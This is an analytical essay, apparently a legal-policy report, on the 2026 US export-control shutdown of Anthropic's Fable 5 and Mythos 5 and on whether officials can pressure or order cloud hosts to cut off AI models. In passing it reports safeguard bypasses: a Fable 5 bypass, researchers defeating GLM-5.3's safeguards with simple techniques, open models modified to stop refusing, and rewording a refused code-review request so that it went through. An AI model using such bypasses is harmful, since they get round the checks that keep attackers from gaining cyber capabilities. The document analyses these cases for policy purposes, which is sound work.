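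**Backpage v. Dart (2015).** Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the sex advertisements on the website Backpage. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and MasterCard on official stationery, demanding that they block card payments for any advertisement on Backpage. He mentioned the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name someone he could work with. Within two days, both companies had blocked payments for all advertisements on Backpage, including ordinary classifieds.

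In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered Sheriff Dart to stop threatening companies that handled Backpage's payments. Posner (2015) compared these threats to killing a person by cutting off the oxygen supply. Visa had sworn that it never felt threatened, but one of its employees had privately told a colleague that the messages from Dart's office could easily pass for blackmail.

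Posner also explained that Visa and MasterCard gave in to a county sheriff because they earned very little from Backpage, while a criminal investigation or bad publicity could have cost them far more. Backpage's entire revenue in 2014 was $135 million, and the two card companies together took in more than $22 billion. A host would face the same choice over a small AI developer. It would think harder about dropping Anthropic, which rents a great deal of computing power and has Amazon as an investor.

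The court restrained the sheriff and made him send the card companies a copy of its order, but it did not require them to serve Backpage again. An AI developer could likewise win its case against an official and still have no host.

**NRA v. Vullo (2024).** Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance that broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and raised other violations unrelated to the group. She allegedly said she would be less interested in those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent insurers and banks letters urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. Lloyd's ended its business with the group in May.

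The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group forcefully and enforce the law against it, but may not use their powers to make its business partners drop it as punishment for its views. It did not matter that the insurance was illegal, or that Vullo had offered leniency instead of threatening a penalty.

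Officials could offer a cloud provider the same kind of bargain, since a company of that size usually has some regulatory dispute it wants to settle. *Vullo* suggests that an official cannot lawfully offer to go easy on a merger or a privacy investigation in return for dropping a developer whose views the official dislikes. The ruling decided only that the case could proceed, and the Court left open whether Vullo could claim immunity from damages.

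In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown enough of a connection between their injuries and the officials. According to a Federalist Society summary, even Jill Hines, the user with the best evidence, could establish only tenuous links. The majority accepted that officials had played a part in some removals, but the platforms had their own reasons and often used their own judgement.

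Under *Murthy*, a developer would have to connect a particular cut-off to a particular official. This should be easier for one model removed on one day than for years of decisions about social media posts. But the *Murthy* plaintiffs wanted an order covering the future, so past removals mattered only as evidence of what might happen next. A developer seeking the same kind of order would have to show that officials were likely to press its host again.

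### Why the cause of a cut-off is hard to prove

A host that drops a customer under government pressure can usually point to some other reason, and under terms like AWS's it may not need one. It also has little incentive to admit that it gave in. Posner warned that officials could exploit this by combining a threat with moral condemnation, because the company would then prefer to say it had acted on principle.

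Backpage won partly because Sheriff Dart's staff left so much evidence. They wrote a memo recommending that he remind the card companies of their possible liability, and issued a press release announcing that his demand "compels" the companies to cut ties. A careful official would telephone the host instead, so the developer would not hear the request and only the official or the host would have any notes. *Vullo* makes it easier to begin a lawsuit, because a judge must at first assume that plausible allegations are true, but the developer still has to know enough to make them.

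Timing can help show why a company cut off a customer. Posner reasoned that the card companies had known for years what Backpage published, so the letter must have caused their sudden reversal. That reasoning would not have worked as well for WikiLeaks, which had moved to AWS only days before Amazon removed it, because Amazon might just have noticed what it was hosting.

Separating government pressure from the company's own judgment would have been even harder in the case of Fable 5. Amazon had already reported the weakness in the model's safeguards, so if AWS had dropped the model on its own initiative on 12 June, after a call from the White House, it would have had a respectable reason of its own. The call might have been decisive, but it would have been impossible to tell.

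Hosts could help by publishing how they handle government demands. Ranking Digital Rights' *F5a. Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* scores companies on whether they clearly disclose their procedures. Google's parent, Alphabet, gets 100%, Microsoft 54% and Amazon zero. The services assessed include shopping sites, so the scores are only a rough guide to practice in the cloud.

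### One telephone call

An AI developer might publicly criticise the Defense Department, and an official there might then phone a host with large military contracts and ask it to drop the developer's model. Whether the call is lawful depends heavily on the details. Courts weigh four factors, none of them decisive alone: the official's words and tone, the official's power, whether the official mentioned consequences, and how the company reacted.

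| What the official does | Likely view of a court | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the model seems dangerous, sends evidence and leaves the decision to the host | Persuasion | Officials may argue for what they want |
| Makes the same request while managing the host's contracts, but never mentions them | Uncertain | Power over the host makes the request harder to refuse, but does not prove a threat |
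| Remarks that the contracts are due for renewal and that the department remembers who its friends are | Coercion | A threat does not have to be explicit |
| Offers to drop an unrelated billing inquiry if the host helps | Coercion | *Vullo* treats such an offer like a threat |
| Demands an answer by tonight, asks for a named contact and keeps calling | Probably coercion, if the calls hint at consequences | Dart's office and the Rhode Island police followed up in similar ways |
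| Criticises the host on television and threatens nothing | Persuasion | Courts doubt that embarrassment alone violates anyone's rights |

The contracts complicate this, because the government is also the host's customer. The officials in *Bantam Books*, *Backpage* and *Vullo* threatened legal trouble. But the test in *Vullo* is whether someone could reasonably understand the official to be threatening "adverse government action", which seems broad enough to include the loss of a contract. For a large host, that could cost more than any fine. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) lists procurement and informal influence as separate ways for governments to shape AI, and an official who threatened a host's contract would be using both.

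The department may still choose what it buys, and telling the host not to use the developer's model for military work would normally be an ordinary purchasing decision. Telling the host to stop serving the developer's civilian customers as well would go much further. Greszler (2026), in the Washington Examiner's *War Department's secondary boycott strategy against Anthropic could backfire*, objects to Hegseth's February statement on these grounds. She compares it to a secondary boycott, in which one side of a dispute makes outsiders choose between it and its opponent. She notes that labour law restricts unions' use of this tactic, but that it is not illegal for the federal government.

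If the official's only concern is that the model helps people break into computer networks, the developer's claim is much weaker, even if the call is just as threatening. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in her separate opinion in *Vullo* that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments enforce most laws by threatening penalties. The developer has to show that the official was suppressing or punishing speech.

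If the developer claims the official was retaliating for its criticism, courts would probably ask whether the criticism was a substantial reason for the call. Even if it was, the official could win by showing that he or she would have made the same call because of the security problem. The law on informal pressure therefore protects a developer much better against an official who dislikes its opinions than against one who is sincerely worried about its model but has misjudged the danger. Against the second kind of official, the developer's protection depends largely on whether the host is willing to ask for evidence and, if necessary, refuse.

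## Whether US law allows an order to cut off a hosted model

A company that receives a formal order must obey it or persuade a court that the official had no power to give it. No court has decided whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as he did on 12 June 2026. Lawyers are divided on this, mainly because they disagree about what counts as an export.

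### The powers behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to someone else within a foreign country.

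US law may also require an export licence when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the deemed-export rule treats that as an export to Canada.

BIS normally publishes its controls. Its main list has more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI's 2024 survey *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. BIS can skip public consultation by using an "is informed" letter, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from shipping certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says these letters usually concern dealings with particular foreign parties, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

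Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never before used the second provision against a commercially available AI model, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

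Neither provision fits Lutnick's letter well. The first concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its fear of foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The government can reasonably reply that, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, a Chinese intelligence officer could have signed up from London, and a letter limited to the listed countries might have kept out only people who were honest about their nationality.

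On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether he had followed the procedure in the second provision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). As they read the Act, the department must consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. They also requested the technical tests behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same capability. They wanted answers by 26 June.

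Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review was needed. He may well be right about the first provision, but that doesn't explain how the department could skip a step that the four members say the second provision requires. S&P Global also reports that Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out that evaluation. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers had praised Fable's safeguards.

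### What a foreign user receives

Suppose an accountant in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet and gets a few lines of text back from a data centre in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* observes that the weights of a model hosted this way never leave the country. Lutnick required a licence to export the model, so the accountant's access would have been unlawful only if Anthropic had exported something by replying. Rozenshtein separates three things that export law might cover: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

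The weights fit best, because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced it. A control on weights would not apply to the accountant. It would apply to foreign staff at Anthropic who work with the weights directly, and it could also apply to a cloud provider. Sending a copy of the weights to a data centre in Ireland takes them out of the United States under any interpretation, so the provider would need a licence to run the model there, even if foreigners could still use it from American machines.

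Even a control on weights would need a fuller legal explanation, because the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified that item.

Rozenshtein thinks the same definition might help the government argue that outputs are controlled. If BIS already controls a tool for breaking into computers, a model's instructions for building or using that tool may themselves be controlled technology. Anthropic plainly delivers each answer to the user, so there would be no dispute over whether it had released anything. But this argument would not cover harmless answers, such as a repaired spreadsheet. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Fable's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones, which is the factual point on which Anthropic and officials disagree. The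 Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not mention outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build.

Access is the broadest of the three, and it is what Anthropic understood the order to cover. It is also the hardest for the government to reconcile with BIS's own past statements. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions since. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a "release" has to reveal something of the underlying technology, and that the mere possibility of access does not count. The Harvard essay applies this to Fable, whose users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

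Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, went further, saying the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic could perhaps have complied by keeping the weights in the country and away from its foreign staff, while leaving the service on for everyone. Few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on that reading, especially if they had to decide on a Friday evening.

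### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply on access is that someone can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by collecting its answers to an enormous number of questions and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of using it to copy its models. If enough answers can transfer the technology, the argument goes, then giving a foreigner access amounts to releasing it gradually.

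The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly cannot. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so sharing it is not a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release.

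That is a good answer for foreigners inside the United States, where the deemed-export rule applies. It is less complete for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export of software. For those users, the objectors need the simpler argument that Anthropic sends them no code. The distillation argument also supports much less than Lutnick ordered. It might justify limits on customers who send millions of prompts, but not on the accountant in Toronto, who sent one.

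In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents a more practical defence and finds it persuasive. It is that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that an official who thinks a bypass could give foreigners a dangerous capability should stop the release first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good reason to use a power quickly, but it rests on the assumption that the department has the power.

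The government might have done better to rely on 15 C.F.R. 744.6, which requires American companies to get a licence before they "support" the military-intelligence work of certain countries. LawAI notes that support includes performing any contract or service that a company knows may help that work. BIS can send "is informed" letters under this rule too. Because the rule covers services, BIS would not have had to show that anything was exported, and it could have written to AWS as easily as to Anthropic. But such a letter would have been far narrower, and could hardly have covered Canadian accountants or Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Mayer Brown does not list this rule among the grounds for the June letter.

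A free-speech challenge would be harder to predict. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. LawAI thinks BIS can usually control private, unpublished software without raising the same problem, and that weights may be easier to restrict than source code because people cannot read them. Neither point covers the text a model writes for its users, which people can read.

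### The question Congress and the courts left open

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the person and the item are in different places and the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*). BIS could also penalise companies that provide the access, so a host that sold a controlled model through its catalogue could itself be penalised.

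Supporters mostly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes this as closing a loophole. But the bill's definition covers more than chips, and it would have mostly settled whether access to Fable 5 was an export. The department would still have had to show that the model was an item it could control.

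Critics of the June letter treat the bill as an admission that BIS lacks the power, since the House would hardly have voted to grant a power BIS already had. The bill's Senate sponsors made a similar point in the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which notes that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. This is suggestive, but one chamber's vote more than seven years later is weak evidence of what the 2018 Act means, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove a doubt. BIS's behaviour may be better evidence. When it acted in November 2026 against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, it put the licence requirement on the chips going into the data centres.

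In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the bill's House sponsor, Lawler, also tried to attach its text to the annual defence bill. It was still pending at the end of June.

A court might have settled the matter sooner. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government because Legion's staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and its emergency economic powers.

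Legion's best argument was probably that officials exceeded their powers. The 2018 Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts export-control decisions from the general statute under which courts review whether an agency acted reasonably. A challenger can still argue that the department acted outside the law or violated the Constitution, but would find it much harder to get a judge to consider whether Fable 5 was really dangerous.

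No judge ruled on either question, because Legion dropped its suit after Lutnick lifted the controls, as its law firm explained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A lawsuit challenging a cut-off order would have trouble continuing once the government lifted the order. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an arms-export case as moot because the State Department had stopped refusing the company's licence applications. It also set aside the lower court's judgment, so no ruling on the dispute remained in force. The government can therefore impose a control, lift it before a judge rules, and use the same legal theory again later.

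Officials have kept that option open, and it can be an effective threat even though its legality is doubtful. In his letter of 26 June, which Axios quotes, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they ignored the voluntary testing framework in President Trump's June executive order. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) doubts that the framework is voluntary when sudden export controls may follow, and cites reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

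### Laws that could bind the host itself

BIS could have sent the June letter to a host, since 744.22(b) lets it inform any person that a licence is required. AWS could then have made the same argument about exports. But export law is about foreigners, and it gives officials no basis for stopping Americans from using a model in the United States. Officials would need another law to make a cloud provider switch off a dangerous model for everyone. LawAI surveyed existing powers and concluded that they could not support a complete system for overseeing frontier AI, though several might support part of one.

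| Law | Whom an order could bind | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Anyone under US jurisdiction, including a host, in dealings that involve a foreign interest | Whether the order fits the statute and its exceptions; courts seldom question the emergency itself |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 (supply-chain risk) | Suppliers to the military's national security systems | Constitutional claims and, in some cases, the required findings; review narrows if the Pentagon withholds its reasons |
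| Defense Production Act, Title I | US companies able to supply what the government demands | Whether the demand fits the Act's wording |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Owners of radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves | Whether a data centre is such a device, a question with no precedent |
| Conditions in federal contracts | Companies that choose to sell to the government | Whether the condition is closely enough linked to economical purchasing |

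The emergency economic powers come closest to authorizing a direct order to a host. Once the president declares an emergency that originates largely abroad, the government may prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, without having to show that anyone exported anything. According to the Harvard essay, US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services.

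Congress limited this power through the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to use the emergency powers to ban US companies from hosting the video app TikTok. A federal judge in Washington blocked the attempt that December, partly because it indirectly regulated the informational materials that users shared. Legion made a similar argument about Fable 5 and its answers.

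The comparison is inexact because a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it, whereas TikTok's users exchange videos they have made and the sanctions rules protect material that already exists. Judges might also see working attack code more as a tool than as information. They would find it difficult to see an essay or a translation that way, so an order that cut off the whole model would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one aimed at hacking.

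Section 3252, one of the laws behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, is much narrower. It lets defence officials exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems to guard against sabotage or subversion by an adversary. They must first find in writing that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon could use the law to make AWS keep Claude out of a military system, but not to make AWS close Anthropic's civilian account. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic has no obvious basis in the statute. An analysis in Lawfare, written before the court rulings, argued that even the designation went beyond the statute and that the required findings were not justified.

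The Defense Production Act of 1950 was meant to get things made, which seems the opposite of cutting off a model. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government can put its own orders first in a company's queue, a power it uses routinely. It may also be able to make companies accept new contracts and to allocate services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

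The government could push out a developer by using either power on a host. A data centre has a limited number of chips, so if the Pentagon placed priority orders for most of them, Anthropic could lose its machines without any official mentioning the company. LawAI also describes how the government might allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions, though it considers this unlikely and calls it unprecedentedly aggressive.

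A court would probably resist such an order. Rozenshtein expects judges to be sceptical when officials claim sweeping authority based on unclear wording, as the Supreme Court was when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Act even lets the president make developers submit their models for testing. But disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a host would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take days.

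Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, which describes a bill to extend them by five years.

The Communications Act of 1934 is the least promising of these laws, although it is the only one that explicitly covers closing equipment down. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close radio stations, as well as devices that emit radio waves within a wide band and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit such waves, so a lawyer could try to argue that the clause covers servers. LawAI reports that no president has used it. A neighbouring clause on wire communication might apply better to a data centre's network links, but it requires a war or the threat of one.

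Federal contracts are perhaps a more effective route. Courts generally let a president attach conditions to government purchases if those conditions have a reasonably close connection to buying economically and efficiently, which LawAI describes as a lenient test. All three hyperscalers sell to the government, so an agency could write a contract clause requiring a host to suspend a model on a named official's written order. The host would then have agreed to the suspension in advance. The clause would be easiest to defend for models that the government uses. Requiring the host to cut off other customers too, such as hospitals and law firms, has little to do with economical purchasing, so a host that objected would have a decent case.

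## Whether a cut-off at the cloud reduces the danger

A lawful order may do little to reduce the danger if the people it targets can reach the same model through another company or get similar help from a different model. How much a cut-off achieves depends mainly on who holds the weights and how good the next-best model is.

### Closed models

A single host can do little to cut off access to a closed model that several companies sell. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current version as available on Anthropic's own platform, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Moving a whole business between clouds can take months, but sending prompts to a different supplier of the same model is much less work. If AWS alone dropped Fable, a determined customer could probably regain access the same day.

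An order to every host would be far stronger, because Anthropic also runs its own service on machines it rents from them. But the hosts would have to shut down those machines as well as remove the model from their catalogues, which would stop Anthropic's other models too.

An order to the developer is the most precise of the three. The developer can disable only the targeted model and ask hosts to remove their copies, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Such an order would not work on a stolen copy, or if the developer refused.

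### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, anyone can copy the weights, share them, remove the safeguards and run the model on unmonitored private machines.

People quickly modify released models to stop them refusing harmful requests. In late August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a relatively small and cheap model. About a week later, the blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) linked to a modified version whose makers said it no longer refused anything in a standard test of harmful requests. Jyn estimated that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-flash at home costs between $5,000 and $15,000.

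Most users still need data centres to run larger models. The full GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. A business serving a million customers would need many machines able to run the model, and so would a criminal group attacking thousands of companies at once. If the big hosts refused to run it, such users would have to pay more, wait longer or use a weaker model.

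That obstacle doesn't last, though. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. Some attacks also need very little computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000. A cut-off at the largest clouds would do little to hinder someone who needed only one attack.

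### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical closed model receives 100 million requests a day: 50 million through the developer's own service, 25 million through Cloud A's catalogue, 15 million through Cloud B's and 10 million through Cloud C's. Clouds A and B run the model themselves, while the developer runs it for Cloud C's customers. After a cut-off, 80% of the affected requests would move to another supplier of the same model within a week if there were room. The developer has enough spare chips for 20 million more requests a day, and each cloud can take on a few million.

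In another hypothetical case, an open-weight model has the same total traffic. The developer's service handles 10%, Clouds A, B and C handle 30%, 20% and 10%, smaller hosts handle 20%, and customers' own machines handle 10%. Customers would again move four fifths of the affected traffic if they could. There is room for another 25 million requests a day outside the three big clouds, and plenty of room within them.

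| Order | Closed model: stopped at first | Closed model: still stopped after a week | Open-weight model: stopped at first | Open-weight model: still stopped after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A drops the model from its service | 25% | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| All three clouds drop it from their services | 50% | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| The developer withdraws it | 60%, then 100% once Clouds A and B follow | 100% | 10% | 2% |

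When all three clouds drop the closed model, customers try to move 40 million requests a day to the developer's own service, which can handle only half of them. Much of the cut-off's effect therefore comes from a shortage of chips, which would ease as the developer rented more. If the three clouds also switched off the machines they rent to the developer, and it had no others, they would stop the closed model completely. The same step would not stop the open-weight model, because smaller hosts and private owners would still have copies.

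Traffic is a poor measure of danger, however. Suppose 1,000 of the closed model's daily requests come from people trying to break into computers, and rival models could handle 900 of them about as well. The order to the developer stops all 1,000 at first, but prevents only 100 a day once the attackers switch to rivals. If rivals could handle only 200, it would prevent 800. Much of the argument about the June shutdown is about which of these cases Fable 5 resembled.

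### How soon substitutes appear

Open-weight models put a rough limit on how long a cut-off stays useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on a general index of ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

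No closed model before Fable 5.1 scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi must score higher than Fable 5. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Even if the government had permanently banned Fable 5 and every closed rival in June, anyone could have downloaded a more capable general model within five months.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity, which was the government's concern. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, and the comparison was made before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public.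 Ament and colleagues thought that model might be better than GLM-5.3 at cybersecurity work.

AISI's own tests of slightly older models had similar results. It found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The June shutdown was much shorter than any of these gaps. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on multi-step tasks at about half the running cost. But it could not replace Fable 5 for hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

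GLM-5.3, a closer substitute, arrived in August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score, so the result doesn't prove that the underlying model was weaker. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

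An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June and wanted an open-weight model of similar strength would therefore have waited about eleven weeks. Attackers willing to use another company's closed model might not have had to wait. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, though an attacker would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and risk losing the account.

### Why a few weeks can still matter

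Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix, find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. It built a working attack on all six. Just opening a malicious web page could have let an attacker steal files from the user's computer.

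The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. If a fix takes a week to reach users and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days. Cutting off the attacker's best model for that week could prevent the attack. But the model is less effective against some targets. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of spending on computing.

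Delay can also help defenders find flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable open-weight models arrived. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

But flaws also have to be fixed once they are found, and the people who fix them can fall behind. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical flaws in October that some people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that security responders were under strain. A short cut-off is most useful when there is a known list of urgent repairs to finish. It can protect users while companies repair one batch of flaws, but it can't make software safe in general because new flaws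 appear all the time.

Who keeps access during the delay also matters. Mythos Preview's limited release gave defenders a strong model and kept it from most attackers. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from both groups, which gave defenders time but removed one of the tools they might have used during it.

### What the June shutdown may have achieved, and what it cost

The shutdown kept everyone from using Fable 5 and its bypass for eighteen days, and Anthropic trained a better filter in that time. If a group linked to China was already using the bypass, as the government reportedly suspected, the group lost a capable tool at short notice. The shutdown may also have interrupted distillation, though only for eighteen days.

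The cut-off probably did only modest harm to ordinary users. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most companies had not yet built it into their products. They could also go back to an older Claude model. The same order a year after launch would have done far more damage, because each business would have had to test whether its software still worked with a replacement. Companies that bought software from other firms might not have known which of their tools relied on the model.

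Security professionals were more worried about losing the models for defence. On 14 June, more than 100 of them sent an open letter, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they wrote that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and named GPT-5.5, two of Anthropic's other model families and the Chinese model Kimi as alternatives. They also said the bypass had only allowed people to check code for security problems, which they did not regard as an offensive capability.

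Defense One (2026) quotes the letter's signatories as arguing that programmers and security teams need AI to fix new and decades-old code faster than adversaries can attack it. The signatories also wanted new AI rules to go through a democratic process, and enforcement to be transparent and give companies enough time to fix problems. Not all of them opposed regulation. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that helped draft the letter, accepts that countries have a right to regulate their companies.

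The letter's argument has some tension, because if Fable 5 was not uniquely good, defenders could also have switched to another model. The best reply is that switching is harder for defenders. A hospital's security team may need approval, a contract and a privacy review before it can put its code into another model, while a criminal can use any model that works. Defenders who had Mythos 5 also lost a version with fewer restrictions, and the general-release models still on sale might have refused some of their legitimate requests.

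The letter's claim about code checking is also a little too reassuring. Forrester, citing the security executive Katie Moussouris, says Fable 5 refused a request to "review this code for security issues", but "fix this code" worked after several manual steps. Programmers routinely make the second request, but a repair shows where the flaw was, and the Firefox experiment shows how an attacker can work backwards from a repair to an attack. Whether that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous depends on how serious the flaws were and how much of the work of turning them into attacks the model would do.

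R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who had read Amazon's findings and thought the government had "scored an own goal" if it was trying to improve national defence. The institute also objected that officials had put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, even though the same technique reportedly worked on it. If so, attackers had an easy alternative and the shutdown achieved very little. But other models may have found the flaws in Amazon's demonstration and still be less capable than Fable 5 on harder targets. One official gave this difference in capability as a reason for singling out Anthropic.

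### Acting before the facts are settled

The government's best argument doesn't depend on whether it was right about the bypass. Officials can turn a model back on, but they can't undo a break-in or recover stolen secrets. On 12 June they had a warning from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Waiting for a full technical review could have given attackers several more days, and Loveless's argument for stopping the release first is strongest for that short period.

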